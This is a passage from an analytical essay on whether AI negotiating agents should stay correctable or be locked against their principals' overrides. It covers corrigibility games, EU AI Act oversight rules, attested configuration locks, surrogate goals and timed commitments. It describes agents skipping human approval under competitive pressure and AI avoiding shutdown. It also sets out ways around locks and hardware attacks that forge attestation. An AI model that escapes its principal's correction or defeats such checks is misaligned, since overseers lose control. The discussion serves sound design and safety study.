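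Garber and colleagues also prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows, or if the AI can tell her everything it has observed. So if an agent gives the baker its complete log and she reads it, the agent loses nothing by leaving every decision to her.

A summary doesn't have this effect, and a fuller one may not lead the agent to consult the human more. In some games, when the AI can say more but still not everything, its best policy is to ask less often. Giving the human more information can have the same result. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when the user knows only the first digit of her version number, and the average payoff is 1. When she knows the full number, the best policy is to ask about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

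These papers don't discuss negotiation, but their lesson applies fairly directly. Suppose the chain's head office sees in a weekly summary that an agent has cut the price of a mixer from $2,650 to $2,450, but can't see that the buyer had produced an advertisement for an identical machine at the lower price. If head office stops the agent, it loses a sound deal. An overseer with a partial view should therefore leave routine, low-stakes moves to the agent, have it ask before making moves that could go badly wrong, and read the log before overruling it.

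The game doesn't justify taking away the override. It treats acting without permission and disabling the off switch as the same move, but in a negotiation the agent can send a counteroffer without asking and the baker can still stop it a minute later. The game also assumes that the human and the AI share the same payoffs, that asking has no downside, and that there is only one round. A wrong mandate breaks the first assumption, because the agent is pursuing something the baker doesn't want. Garber and colleagues also warn that the payoff may not capture everything the human cares about, so avoiding shutdown to maximise it may be a concern.

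In the file example, Nayebi's agent would wait no matter what either side knew, and the average result would be 1 instead of 1.75. Supporters of open overrides can accept that loss because they get an agent that doesn't decide for itself when its principal is worth consulting.

### Commitments that nobody can take back

Even if a mandate contains no mistakes, an agent that can bind itself irrevocably may be dangerous. Hammond and colleagues call the power to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it can help parties trust each other, but it also enables extortion and can prevent recourse when the stakes are high. Their extreme example is the Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. The threat was credible because the system was automatic and largely irrevocable, but for the same reason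 there would have been little chance to call off a launch triggered in error.

A friendly commitment can also go wrong if others adapt to it. Hammond and colleagues mention the seafood chain Red Lobster, whose bankruptcy has been partly blamed on its "Endless Shrimp" deal.

Two bargainers can make incompatible commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that want the same resource. Each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it, but neither can immediately verify what the other has locked in. Both may lock in 60% before learning that the other has too.

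If the surplus is 100 and neither successor can accept less than 60, there is no deal and both sides get nothing. If either side had kept its override, it could have lowered its demand to 40, which is better than 0, and the other would have received its 60. If both sides keep their overrides, each may hold out for a while in the hope that the other gives way, but they can still reach an agreement.

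Parties may be tempted to take the risk anyway. Suppose that without locks they would split a surplus of 100 evenly. If one party locks in 60 while the other stays open, the other gets 40. If both lock in 60, there is no deal and both get nothing. Let *q* be the chance that the other side has locked. Locking brings 60(1 − *q*) on average, and staying open brings 50(1 − *q*) + 40*q*. Locking is better whenever *q* is below one in five, so each side is tempted to lock when it thinks the other probably hasn't. In this example, though, a lock only moves 10 from one party to the other and sometimes destroys the whole 100.

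Other commitments make cooperation possible. The buyer who wouldn't spend 20 on inspection and transport would have gone ahead if the seller could have bound herself. The Center on Long-Term Risk also sees promise in conditional commitments, under which an AI cooperates if and only if the other side has committed to the same policy. A principal who keeps every override open gives up some of these gains, though reputation can replace part of them. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers, so that others can check an agent's past behavior instead of relying on a device that binds it.

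### Why competitors might stop asking their humans

A principal might accept all of this and still give up her ability to intervene because her rivals have given up theirs. Hammond and colleagues note that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human can't intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions to AI. Speed creates a similar pressure. If the baker's agent needs an hour to get her approval and another seller's agent can agree to a deal immediately, the pizzeria may buy from the other seller.

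Agrawal and colleagues show how such pressure can undo corrigibility even when every agent is corrigible on its own. In their illustration, two countries have AI systems that respond to cyber threats, and both detect a weakness in the world's undersea cables. Each system can act immediately or wait for human approval. If the other system is off, waiting is worth 5 and acting 4, so each would wait. When both are running, the payoffs are as follows, with the first system's payoff listed first:

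| | Second system acts | Second system waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First system acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| **First system waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

If both systems wait, neither gains by acting instead, but if both act, switching to waiting would lower a system's payoff from 3 to 2. Two systems that would each consult a human when alone can therefore end up consulting nobody, and both do worse than if both had waited.

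This example falls outside the paper's formal model, in which all parties share the same payoff. In that model, a group of individually corrigible agents is also corrigible if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, but small departures from that sum can mean this no longer holds. With competing sellers the departure is large, because once one has sold the pizzeria a mixer, the other's offer is worth much less.

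Competition on speed is mostly a reason to drop the approval step, not the override. The baker can let her agent close deals at once, within limits, and still keep the power to stop it or change its orders during the talks. Competing on speed also makes her less likely to intervene in time, but she doesn't have to give up the power to do so.

The payoffs in the cyber example also favor restraint more than the bad outcome suggests. A system does better by acting only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. Below that threshold, waiting is better, so a credible assurance that the other side will consult its humans can be enough to justify waiting. Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing the rules of such interactions to reward deference.

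Assurance doesn't work as well when two parties are dividing a surplus. In the example of the 60% demands, a party that is confident the other side has kept its override open has more reason to lock its own. A marketplace that wanted to prevent locks would have to forbid them and check for violations, because each participant would gain by being the only one to lock. Without a common rule, a principal who keeps her overrides open bears the loss alone.

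### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it is doing, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. A high-risk negotiating agent that nobody could stop until the talks ended would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

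Most negotiating agents, however, probably fall outside the article. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't automatically high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is intended for use in an area listed in Annex III. Those areas don't include selling used kitchen equipment, but they do include employment and credit assessment, so the article could cover an agent that screens job applicants and negotiates their pay, or one that judges a borrower's creditworthiness while negotiating a loan.

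General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider limits its intended purpose and consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Article 14 may therefore apply if a provider advertises that its agent can negotiate anything.

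The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, the start date is 2 August 2028.

Even then, firms that use agents will have lighter duties under the Act than firms that build them. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that providers must design for oversight and tell users how to carry it out, but users have no clear duty to put those measures in place. Users must still assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and suspend it if risks to health, safety or fundamental rights arise. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that a person can follow an agent's behavior in real time, or that its actions can always be reversed. For example, stopping the baker's agent won't cancel a contract it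 has already signed for her new mixer.

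## The case for locking the agent until the negotiation ends

A *configuration lock* is a technical barrier that keeps an agent's mandate, model and tools unchanged during a negotiation. A baker who locks her agent can't correct the serial number halfway through, so she has to check it before she starts. In exchange, the pizzeria can treat what the agent has announced as settled.

The lock prevents both loosening and tightening of the agent's instructions, so it protects commitments that a one-way rule would not. The seller can't lower her minimum price after a poor offer, or raise it once the buyer has paid for inspection and transport. Bob can't forbid his agent to give in when Alice threatens to burn her money, so she has no reason to go back to the ads.

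Locks also let agents cooperate conditionally. Suppose two bakeries could save money by sharing a delivery van, and their agents need true order figures to plan the route. If both send true figures, each bakery gains 3. If both send false ones, each gains 1. If only one sends false figures, it gains 4 and the other gains 0. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each bakery gains 1 more by lying, whatever the other does, so both lie.

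Each bakery could instruct its agent to send true figures if and only if the other agent is locked into the same instruction. Both bakeries would then gain 3, and one that departed from the arrangement would receive false figures and gain at most 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AIs could make conditional commitments like this one through subagents "bound to auditable instructions". The instruction must be locked as well as readable, because otherwise its owner could replace it as soon as the other side had read it.

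A locked agent can even handle secrets that its principal would never tell the other side. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models an inventor who can't sell an idea without describing it to an investor, who could then use it without paying. Both send agents into a sealed computing environment. The inventor's agent describes the idea, the investor's agent bargains under a budget cap, and if either agent walks out, the system deletes the session. If the idea is worth 100 with the investor's backing and 40 without it, an inventor with no protection keeps quiet and makes 40. With the sealed environment, she makes 70 in the model and the investor makes 30.

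This result is theoretical, and its main version assumes perfect security and agents that make no errors. But it is also relevant to an ordinary sale, because the pizzeria's agent could reveal in a sealed environment that it can pay $2,600, and the baker couldn't use the figure to raise her minimum price.

### How sure the counterpart has to be

A lock strengthens a demand only if the counterpart believes the lock is binding. As before, let *p* be the probability the buyer assigns to a revision, but now assume that the seller would lower her floor whenever the lock allowed it. A floor of 70 out of 100 holds only while *p* is below about 0.30, and a floor of 90 only while *p* is below about 0.10.

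The highest floor that will hold is therefore about 100(1 − *p*), so a higher demand needs a more reliable lock. The seller loses about one unit of the surplus for each percentage point of doubt.

A seller who overestimates the buyer's confidence can end up worse off than if she had no lock. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and she locks in a floor of 85. The buyer expects about 20 from a low offer and 15 from meeting her demand, so he offers 1. Her agent refuses, and both get nothing. Without the lock, she could have taken the 1. Since she can only guess at *p*, she should set the floor some way below the highest one she thinks would hold.

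Small doubts about a lock also add up. If the buyer thinks each of the five places where a mandate can sit is 95% likely to be secure, and that the risks are independent, the chance that all five are secure is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. That makes *p* about 0.23, so a floor of 70 holds and a floor of 90 fails. At 92% each, *p* is about 0.34, and even the floor of 70 fails.

### How to build a lock

For the baker, a full lock would work like this:

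1. She lists everything that has to stay fixed: the system prompt, the memory, the tools, the model and its settings, and who may send the agent messages.
2. A program computes a *cryptographic hash* of the list and the files it refers to. A hash is a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one comma in the prompt produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second prompt with the same one.
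3. The agent starts inside trusted hardware, which records the hash of what it has loaded and signs a report.
4. The pizzeria gets a fresh report with every message and checks that the hash hasn't changed.
5. The key needed to sign the sale stays where only the locked agent can use it, and only within its limits.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that names an agent's model and contains a hash of its complete set of tools. An agent loses access if its current tools don't match its certificate. This is meant to catch changes that could go unnoticed, such as an agent certified to write and test code picking up a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The system also keeps tamper-evident records of what agents do. Zhou tested it on chains of 5 to 20 agents making real calls to language models, and it detected all seven attack scenarios with no false alarms.

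*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) also checks the system prompt. Just before each call to the model, its monitor compares the model, the tools and a hash of the prompt with the approved versions, and it refuses to run the agent if anything differs. This was a software simulation, though. The checks ran in the same process as everything else and produced no signed report. The baker could use such a system to detect tampering with her agent, but the pizzeria would have to take her word for the result.

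The report can convince an outsider only if it comes from something the baker doesn't control. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and, according to *AI Identity* (2026), even from the hardware's owner. It also supports *remote attestation*, a signed statement of what code is running, which someone elsewhere can check.

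Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a working example in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They put OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools, inside a published program that filters what the agent receives and sends. When the program starts, the hardware computes the program's hash. For each reply, the hardware signs a document containing that hash and a hash of the incoming message and the reply. The recipient checks the signature, compares the program's hash with one computed from the published code, and confirms that the message and reply match.

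The team then tested the check by changing a line of the filter 10 times, a byte of the signed document 100 times and the reply 100 times, and it detected every change. Running in trusted hardware made the system about 34% slower on average, and producing each document took another tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.19 an hour, against about $0.01 for an ordinary one that could run the agent, which is affordable for a mixer and negligible for a bond trade.

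The hardware measured the filter but not the agent's own prompt, which was added afterwards because Jin and colleagues wanted developers to be able to keep it private. The baker could therefore put a rule against selling below $2,650 in the published program, and the pizzeria could verify the rule without seeing her prompt, which mentions $2,400.

The model is harder to lock than the prompt. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that attestation can cover a whole virtual machine, including the model's weights. But most agents connect over the internet to a model running on its provider's computers. OpenClaw did this in the experiment, so the signed document could show which service the program had called but not which weights had produced the answer. *VET Your Agent* (2025) concludes that no existing proof system is sufficient for such agents. Trusted hardware suits models that run locally,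 but using it for a hosted model would require the provider to change how it serves customers.

A partial substitute is to run the recorded inputs through the declared model again and check whether the answers differ more than expected. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that the consistency of their answers varied by a factor of 5.8, so the method suits some models much better than others. In a negotiation, anyone rerunning the inputs would also need to see the baker's prompt, so she is unlikely to let the pizzeria do it.

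### Who can sign the deal

Attestation lets the pizzeria verify which agent it is dealing with, but the baker can still sell the mixer through a different one. To prevent that, the lock has to cover the power to sign. A digital signature requires a secret key, and the baker can store the key where she can't access it herself.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains (2026)* describes how Turnkey, a key-management service, does this. Trusted hardware holds the key and signs only if the request satisfies a policy. A policy could forbid any contract for the mixer priced below $2,650.

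A *smart contract* can hold the same authority. It is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, and it runs as written unless its own rules allow a change. In *HOT Protocol*, Volnov, Kuksa and Zhevlakov (2025) present their design for contracts that own private keys, which a network of computers manages for them. *Dstack* (2025) describes a system in which a smart contract records approved code hashes, and trusted hardware can't run a new version until the contract authorises it. The contract can require several people to approve each change.

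What a lock prevents depends on who can open it. Suppose a change to the mandate needs signatures from both the baker and the pizzeria. The pizzeria will never agree to a higher floor, so this rule prevents tightening. Likewise, Alice would never let Bob withdraw his agent's concession. But if the baker wants to lower her floor after a poor offer, the pizzeria will gladly sign. A lock that both sides can open together therefore protects promises and surrogate goals, but not demands. To protect a demand, the lock must stay shut even when both sides want to open it.

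*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents the most complete design for restricting an agent's actions. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The agent may spend at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Before signing, both parties use remote attestation to check the program that will enforce these terms. The agent must then attach to every action a mathematical proof that it complies with the contract, and the program blocks any action without a valid proof. The program also holds the agency's €300 fee and pays it once the agent proves that the bookings and visa are complete, so the family can't withhold the money.

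The terms hold for any agent, even a malicious or hijacked one. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked the underlying mathematics with Lean, a program for verifying proofs, but they haven't yet tested whether agents can find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough for real work. They also warn that the same method could make threats more credible, and suggest that some contracts might need extra approval or disclosure.

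Their design shows that a demand needs only a narrow lock. If no signature is possible below $2,650, the baker can edit the prompt, clear the memory or switch models, and the floor still holds. She could correct a clumsy description of the mixer in the middle of the talks without weakening her position. To prevent tightening, the enforcing program would also need a rule that it must accept $2,650 from the pizzeria if offered. (It could stop applying after a set date.)

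Surrogate goals require locking much more of the agent. Alice has to know how often Bob's agent gives in, and almost anything about the agent can affect that, including its model and the wording of its prompt.

Neither kind of lock fixes a mistake in what it protects. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The agent could satisfy every term and still book a useless trip. They propose having an AI assistant search for such outcomes and show them to the user before signing. It might show the baker an example of a sale that meets every condition but leaves her without her new mixer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists binding devices such as smart contracts alongside more familiar protections, including human approval before irreversible deals and cancellation periods.

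### Ways around a lock

The baker can most easily get around a lock on her agent by starting another agent with a floor of $2,400 and having it write to the pizzeria. Every report from the locked agent is still genuine, but that agent no longer decides anything. Giving the locked agent exclusive signing authority solves this if the law and the parties recognise no other way to sell the mixer.

The owners can usually make a deal another way, because they can talk to each other. If the pizzeria offers $2,450 and the locked agent refuses, both owners would still prefer a sale to no sale, and they can agree to one by telephone. A pizzeria that expects this call will make the low offer, as it would against an agent with no lock. For the lock to work, the baker has to give up control of the mixer as well as the agent, as in the warehouse example.

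How easily she can do that depends on what she is selling. Digital money is simple because a smart contract can hold it directly. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an agent can already promise a conditional payment by writing such a contract, which the other agent can read for itself. But the contract needs a reliable digital source for the facts it depends on, and no such source will report a deal made in person by handshake. Personal services are the hardest case. A consultant can't deposit next month's work in a warehouse, so she can always offer it directly to the client for less.

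The baker could also get around the lock through the agent itself. Zhou's hash leaves out memory and user preferences because they change from one conversation to the next. That makes sense for catching an agent that has acquired a new tool, but it would let the baker insert the line about a café offering $2,600. She could also use the agent's tools. When a tool's code is private, Zhou's certificate covers only its public description, which gives its name, version, and input and output formats. If the agent consults a price list on the baker's server, she can change the list without changing the hash.

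Another problem for the restaurant chain is that the locked agent may refer hard cases to an orchestrator that isn't locked, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* doesn't recheck agents that a request reaches later, in another office or organisation. If the agent has to ask the orchestrator whether to accept $2,450, locking the agent does very little to keep new instructions from affecting the decision.

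With all these channels closed, nobody on the baker's side can tell the agent that the mixer has broken down or that another buyer has paid for it. The agent still has to read the pizzeria's messages, so it remains open to pressure and prompt injection, and nobody can send it a warning. Putting the price floor in a separate program limits how low the agent can go on price, but wouldn't stop it from giving away the baker's home address.

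Finally, whoever owns the computer may be able to tamper with it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that an attestation report shows that a program is running on a genuine chip but not where the chip is, so the computer could be in the back room of the bakery. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that location matters because of two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which place a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. The device exploits the fact that current processors encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time. On some Intel systems, an attacker can extract the key that signs the reports and then forge them. A fix would require new hardware, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for one as of 2026.

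Sakurai proposes proving who looks after the machine. An organisation, such as a cloud company, signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The counterpart checks that the identifier in the attestation report matches one of these certificates. In tests on Intel systems, this added about 5 milliseconds. It protects against a baker who pretends that her own computer is in a data centre, but not against the data centre's staff, so both sides still have to trust the company that runs it.

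How much these risks matter depends on the stakes. In the model by Stephenson and colleagues, trusted hardware is safe only up to a certain value, beyond which the gain from breaking in exceeds the expected penalty. Spreading the secret over several providers raises that limit. No one will tamper with memory slots to gain $200 on a used mixer, so the pizzeria should worry far more about the telephone. Negotiators handling a large takeover or a bond portfolio would have to consider both.

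### Which surrogate goals are hardest to undo

Researchers have made more progress on implementing surrogate goals than on making them credible. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each contains an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same to carry out. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn its own money. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and measured whether a model with the surrogate goal gave in to threats to burn money as often as the unmodified model gave in to ordinary threats.

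They tried four methods of installing the goal. The simplest was a prompt that explained the idea and asked the model to adopt it. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, which taught the model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones. The third used *scaffolding*, a program that calls the model several times. The first call checks whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a second call rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, and a third answers the rewritten version without any mention of surrogate goals. The fourth used the same scaffolding, but with a fine-tuned model for the rewriting.

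The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, so the surrogate goal should have made no difference.

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Average change when nobody makes a threat | How Bob could undo it midway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5 percentage points if the model reasons first, over 10 if not | Delete or contradict a paragraph |
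| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points | Switch back to the original model |
| Scaffolding | Close behind fine-tuning, with or without the trained rewriter | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model | Remove the call that detects surrogate threats |

The prompt had other side effects. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions, though GPT-4's scores didn't fall. Scaffolding had almost no effect on other behaviour, since text without a surrogate threat goes to the model unchanged. Oesterheld and colleagues favour scaffolding overall.

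The evidence is dated, because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, and that model is now several generations old. It was also poor at rewriting threats, and refused so often that the scaffolding produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers wrote prompts to correct both habits. The agents faced a single choice between giving in and refusing, and nobody tried to change their instructions along the way.

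All three methods need a lock because Bob could undo any of them. The prompt is the easiest to undo, since Bob can do it in one sentence, perhaps without editing the original text. Undoing the scaffolding takes a small change to the program to remove the detection call. The model will then probably refuse to give in to a threat to burn money, because the threat is harmless to Bob. If Bob can choose which model answers, he can undo fine-tuning by changing the model name in the settings back to the untrained one.

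Alice can check some of these methods more easily than others. If she inspects fine-tuned weights, she learns almost nothing about how often the agent will give in, and if another company hosts the model, she can't inspect them at all. Scaffolding is a short program, which she can read and verify by its hash. She can see that the input to the call that makes the decision never reveals that the original threat was a surrogate. As long as detection and rewriting work, the agent must treat both kinds of threat alike. I think this makes scaffolding the best candidate for a lock, even though fine-tuning matched the desired responses slightly better. Alice would still need assurance that Bob hasn't swapped the model behind the calls.

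The order of Bob's commitments also matters, because surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, as the Center on Long-Term Risk notes. If Bob installs the goal first and then lets the agent decide how stubborn to be, the agent will already care about the fire when it decides, which removes Bob's temptation to take a harder line. But if he locks the agent before he has thought of surrogate goals, he can't add one when Alice appears, and she will threaten him with the ads.

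## The case for binding the agent only for a stated time

In 2021, Nisan posted a short story, *April 15, 2040*, on the forum LessWrong. In it, an AI assistant asks its user to sign an agreement with the tax authority. The user would stop committing tax fraud, and the authority would not prosecute his past frauds. He asks whether he could sign and then cheat anyway. The assistant explains that to sign, it must commit to never breaking the agreement, even if he orders it to.

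A reader commented that the assistant has to give up its corrigibility to make such a deal. Apparently it was Nisan who replied that this exception would be very worrying, and that two milder measures might be enough for now. The first was to put resources in escrow. The second was to let the AI make very short-lived commitments that its user can't override, during "atomic actions" such as a purchase. A *timed lock* is a configuration lock or binding offer that expires at a stated time. It extends the second idea from an instant to hours or days.

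### Actions that either finish or don't happen

In computing, an atomic operation either completes or leaves everything as it was. To transfer $2,450 from the pizzeria to the baker, a bank takes the money out of one account and puts it into the other. If the power fails between these two steps, the bank's software undoes the first, so the money isn't lost.

An agent could handle a purchase in the same way. If the principal's order to cancel arrives before the purchase begins, the agent obeys. If it arrives during the half-second the purchase takes, the agent ignores it until the purchase has succeeded or failed. The principal gives up almost nothing, because she is very unlikely to notice a mistake and cancel in that time. This also gives the counterpart some protection, because if payment and ownership change hands in one atomic action, the baker can't take the pizzeria's money and then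 tell her agent to keep the mixer.

The tax agreement in the story partly works like this. The user asks whether he could sign and then get a different assistant to help with his taxes. He can't, because this year's return has to be attached to the signature, so for this year at least, he has nothing left to break later.

An atomic purchase starts too late to protect a demand, though, because the pizzeria makes its offer beforehand, while the baker can still lower her floor. It also doesn't help a buyer who must first spend 20 on inspection and transport, since the seller can raise her price until he pays. In both cases the agent has to stay bound for longer.

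There is some evidence that counterparts value even a brief commitment. *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* (2026) examines a Japanese online market where some buyers promise in their messages to pay immediately. Sellers accepted these buyers' offers more often. A buyer who made the promise could ask for a discount about 20% larger, such as $12 off instead of $10, with the same chance of success. These buyers were also 8.9 percentage points less likely to walk away after the seller accepted. But they chose to make the promise and were probably more serious to begin with, so the figures don't show how much a binding promise would add.

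### Firm offers and paid options

Merchants had this problem long before AI agents. Under an older rule in US law, a seller who promised to keep an offer open could withdraw it anyway, unless the buyer had given something in return, which lawyers call *consideration*. Section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly all US states have adopted for the sale of goods, makes an exception for *firm offers*. The text in the D.C. Council's *28:2 205* sets these conditions:

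- A merchant makes the offer, and it is an offer to buy or sell goods.
- The offer is in a signed record and gives an assurance that it will stay open.
- If that assurance appears on a form supplied by the other side, the merchant has signed it separately.

The merchant then can't withdraw the offer during the time it states, or for a reasonable time if it states none, up to a maximum of three months. According to the official comment, the merchant may renew the offer after that, and a buyer who gives consideration can have a longer period from the start. The consideration makes the offer an *option contract*. UpCounsel's *Firm Offer Contract Law Explained* gives the example of a supplier who promises to hold a price on 1,000 units for four months. The first three months may bind without payment, but the fourth binds only if the buyer has given something for it.

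An AI agent that bargains by telephone can't make a firm offer by voice alone, because the comment excludes oral offers even in trades that customarily rely on them. An agent that bargains in writing can meet the requirements more easily. New York required a "signed writing" until 3 June 2026, as Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-205* shows, and now requires a signed record, which can be electronic. It is less clear whether the baker counts as a merchant. UpCounsel limits the term to people who regularly deal in the goods, which would exclude her, but the Code's definition is wider and may cover someone selling equipment from her business.

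A firm offer stops a seller from raising her price but not from lowering it. If the baker signs an offer to sell at $2,650 until Friday, she can't withdraw it on Thursday to ask for more, so the pizzeria can safely pay for a van. But she can still accept $2,450, so the offer doesn't convince the pizzeria that she will hold out for $2,650. For that, she would need a lock that stops her agent from selling for less until Friday.

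*New Mechanism for Multiagent Extensible Negotiations* (2014) gives software agents similar rules. A supplier's agent states how long its proposal remains valid. During that period, the customer's agent can drop out at no cost, but a supplier that cancels pays a penalty. When the period ends, the supplier may quote a higher or lower price. This gives the customer a free option, which it can use to press other suppliers for a better price. The baker could charge for such an option. For example, the pizzeria could pay her $50 to hold the mixer at $2,650 until Friday, which would give her some compensation for turning other buyers away.

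### How long a lock has to last

A timed lock protects a demand only if it lasts long enough that the counterpart would rather pay than wait. In the example with a surplus of 100 and a floor of 70, the seller's agent refuses anything below 70 until the lock expires. The seller can then lower the floor, and the buyer makes a final offer of 1, which she accepts. Each round of delay cuts the buyer's gain by 10%, perhaps because he needs the goods soon or because there is a one-in-ten chance each round that somebody else buys them.

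If the buyer meets the demand immediately, he keeps 30. If he waits *n* rounds, he gets about 100 × 0.9ⁿ. That comes to 31.4 after 11 rounds and 28.2 after 12. He will therefore sit out a lock of 11 rounds, but pay the 70 if he would have to wait 12. Higher demands and more patient buyers both call for longer locks:

| Floor | Rounds needed if delay costs the buyer 10% a round | Rounds needed if it costs him 1% a round |
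| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 7 | 69 |
| 70 | 12 | 120 |
| 90 | 22 | 230 |

A lock that is slightly too short is worse than no lock. If it lasts 11 rounds, the buyer waits until it ends and then offers 1. By then, delay has destroyed about two-thirds of the surplus, and the seller gets no more than she would have got at the start without a lock. Since she can only guess how patient the buyer is, she needs to make the lock somewhat longer than her estimate requires.

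Measuring a lock in rounds can mislead a seller who uses an AI agent. If the agents exchange offers every ten seconds, 12 rounds take two minutes. A buyer who loses 1% of his gain per day loses almost nothing in that time, so he will wait. The lock would have to last 120 days, or more than a million rounds, to hold a floor of 70 against him. That is longer than the three months for which a merchant can make a firm offer without payment. A principal who can't correct her agent for four months loses most of the safety that a timed lock was meant to preserve.

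A short lock can still work when an outside event gives the other side a reason not to wait for it to end. If the pizzeria's only mixer has broken and it has to cater a wedding on Saturday, a lock that lasts until Sunday may be enough. The baker could also arrange for an auctioneer to collect the mixer on Friday, provided that she can't cancel the auction when a low offer arrives. It therefore makes sense to tie a lock to an event instead of a number of rounds. The Code similarly lets a firm offer stay open until a named event, as long as the event happens within three months.

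### Standoffs before a deadline

If the talks end when the lock does, the buyer can't wait for the seller to become free. But both may hold out until the last moment. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) cites experiments in which most agreements came in the final seconds before a deadline. It also cites research suggesting that at least a third of negotiations may miss the deadline, and more than half in some settings, though a moderate deadline can improve the outcome.

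Some of this delay depends on how hard it is to back down. In *Partially revocable commitments in a negotiation with a deadline*, Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina (2004) model a buyer and a seller who divide a surplus, here 100. In each round, one of them, chosen at random, makes an offer. After any refusal, the deadline may arrive. If it does, one of them, again chosen at random, makes a final offer, and if the other refuses it, both get nothing.

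The seller becomes committed by refusing offers. Once she has turned one down, she loses something by accepting a worse one, and she cannot accept a much worse one. A human representative is often in this position, because he would have trouble explaining to his principal why he took 30 after refusing 40.

Suppose the seller has refused 40, and she loses 1 for every unit below 40 that she later accepts. If she can go as low as 8, a buyer who makes the final offer will offer 20. At that price, her loss of 20 cancels her gain and leaves her with nothing. If she can't go below 36, the buyer has to offer 36, and she keeps 32 after a loss of 4.

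When the seller can go as low as 8, refusing 40 earns her nothing at the deadline, so she has less reason to turn down good offers, and the two may agree immediately. When she can't go below 36, refusing any serious offer strengthens her position. A patient buyer therefore makes only offers she is sure to refuse, and the two agree only when the seller makes an offer or the deadline arrives.

Let ε be the largest fraction of a refused offer that the seller can give up, and let λ be her cost for each unit she gives up. Calabuig and colleagues show that the standoff arises between patient players when ε is less than 1/(1 + λ). In the illustration λ is 1, so the threshold is one half, and the standoff arises if the seller can't go below 20.

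She benefits from her commitment even when it causes delay. If the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving after each refusal and each round of delay reduces the deal's value by 1%, their formula gives her about 53 and the buyer about 46, compared with 50 each without the commitment. The standoff wastes only about 1 because each round of delay loses so little. Still, in the model, a lock that the principal can open at a cost is better than one she can't open at all, since the first can keep some bargaining power without forcing a delay.

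Setting a later deadline may not help. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) models a party that can't adjust its behavior to the stage of the talks. Such a party can rationally refuse a bad offer even in the last round, so a final ultimatum is less effective against it. When the parties in the model are patient, a later deadline doesn't change the probability of delay. An agent that follows one fixed rule throughout its lock is similarly rigid, although its principal can change the rule when the lock expires.

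The expiry date can also reveal too much. Calabuig and colleagues cite Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), who studied software agents that bargain for their users. A known deadline weakens such an agent, so it is better for the user to tell it how fast the deal loses value than to give it a cutoff date. If the restaurant chain must empty its closed branches by the end of the month, it shouldn't let all forty locks expire that day, because buyers could guess why.

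Timed locks reduce the damage when both sides lock in incompatible demands. If two parties each permanently lock in a demand for 60% of the surplus, they lose all of it. If their locks expire after three rounds and each round destroys 10% of the remaining surplus, they still have about 73% of the original surplus to divide.

In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) studies a repeated version, where both parties get nothing in any period when their commitments clash. In some equilibria, the parties waste very little if they are patient and committing costs little. But each agreement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, which can make parties reluctant to concede. A dealer who buys the chain's mixers one at a time would expect the price of the first to apply to the second, so the chain has reason to hold firm on the first even after its lock expires.

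### Renewing the lock

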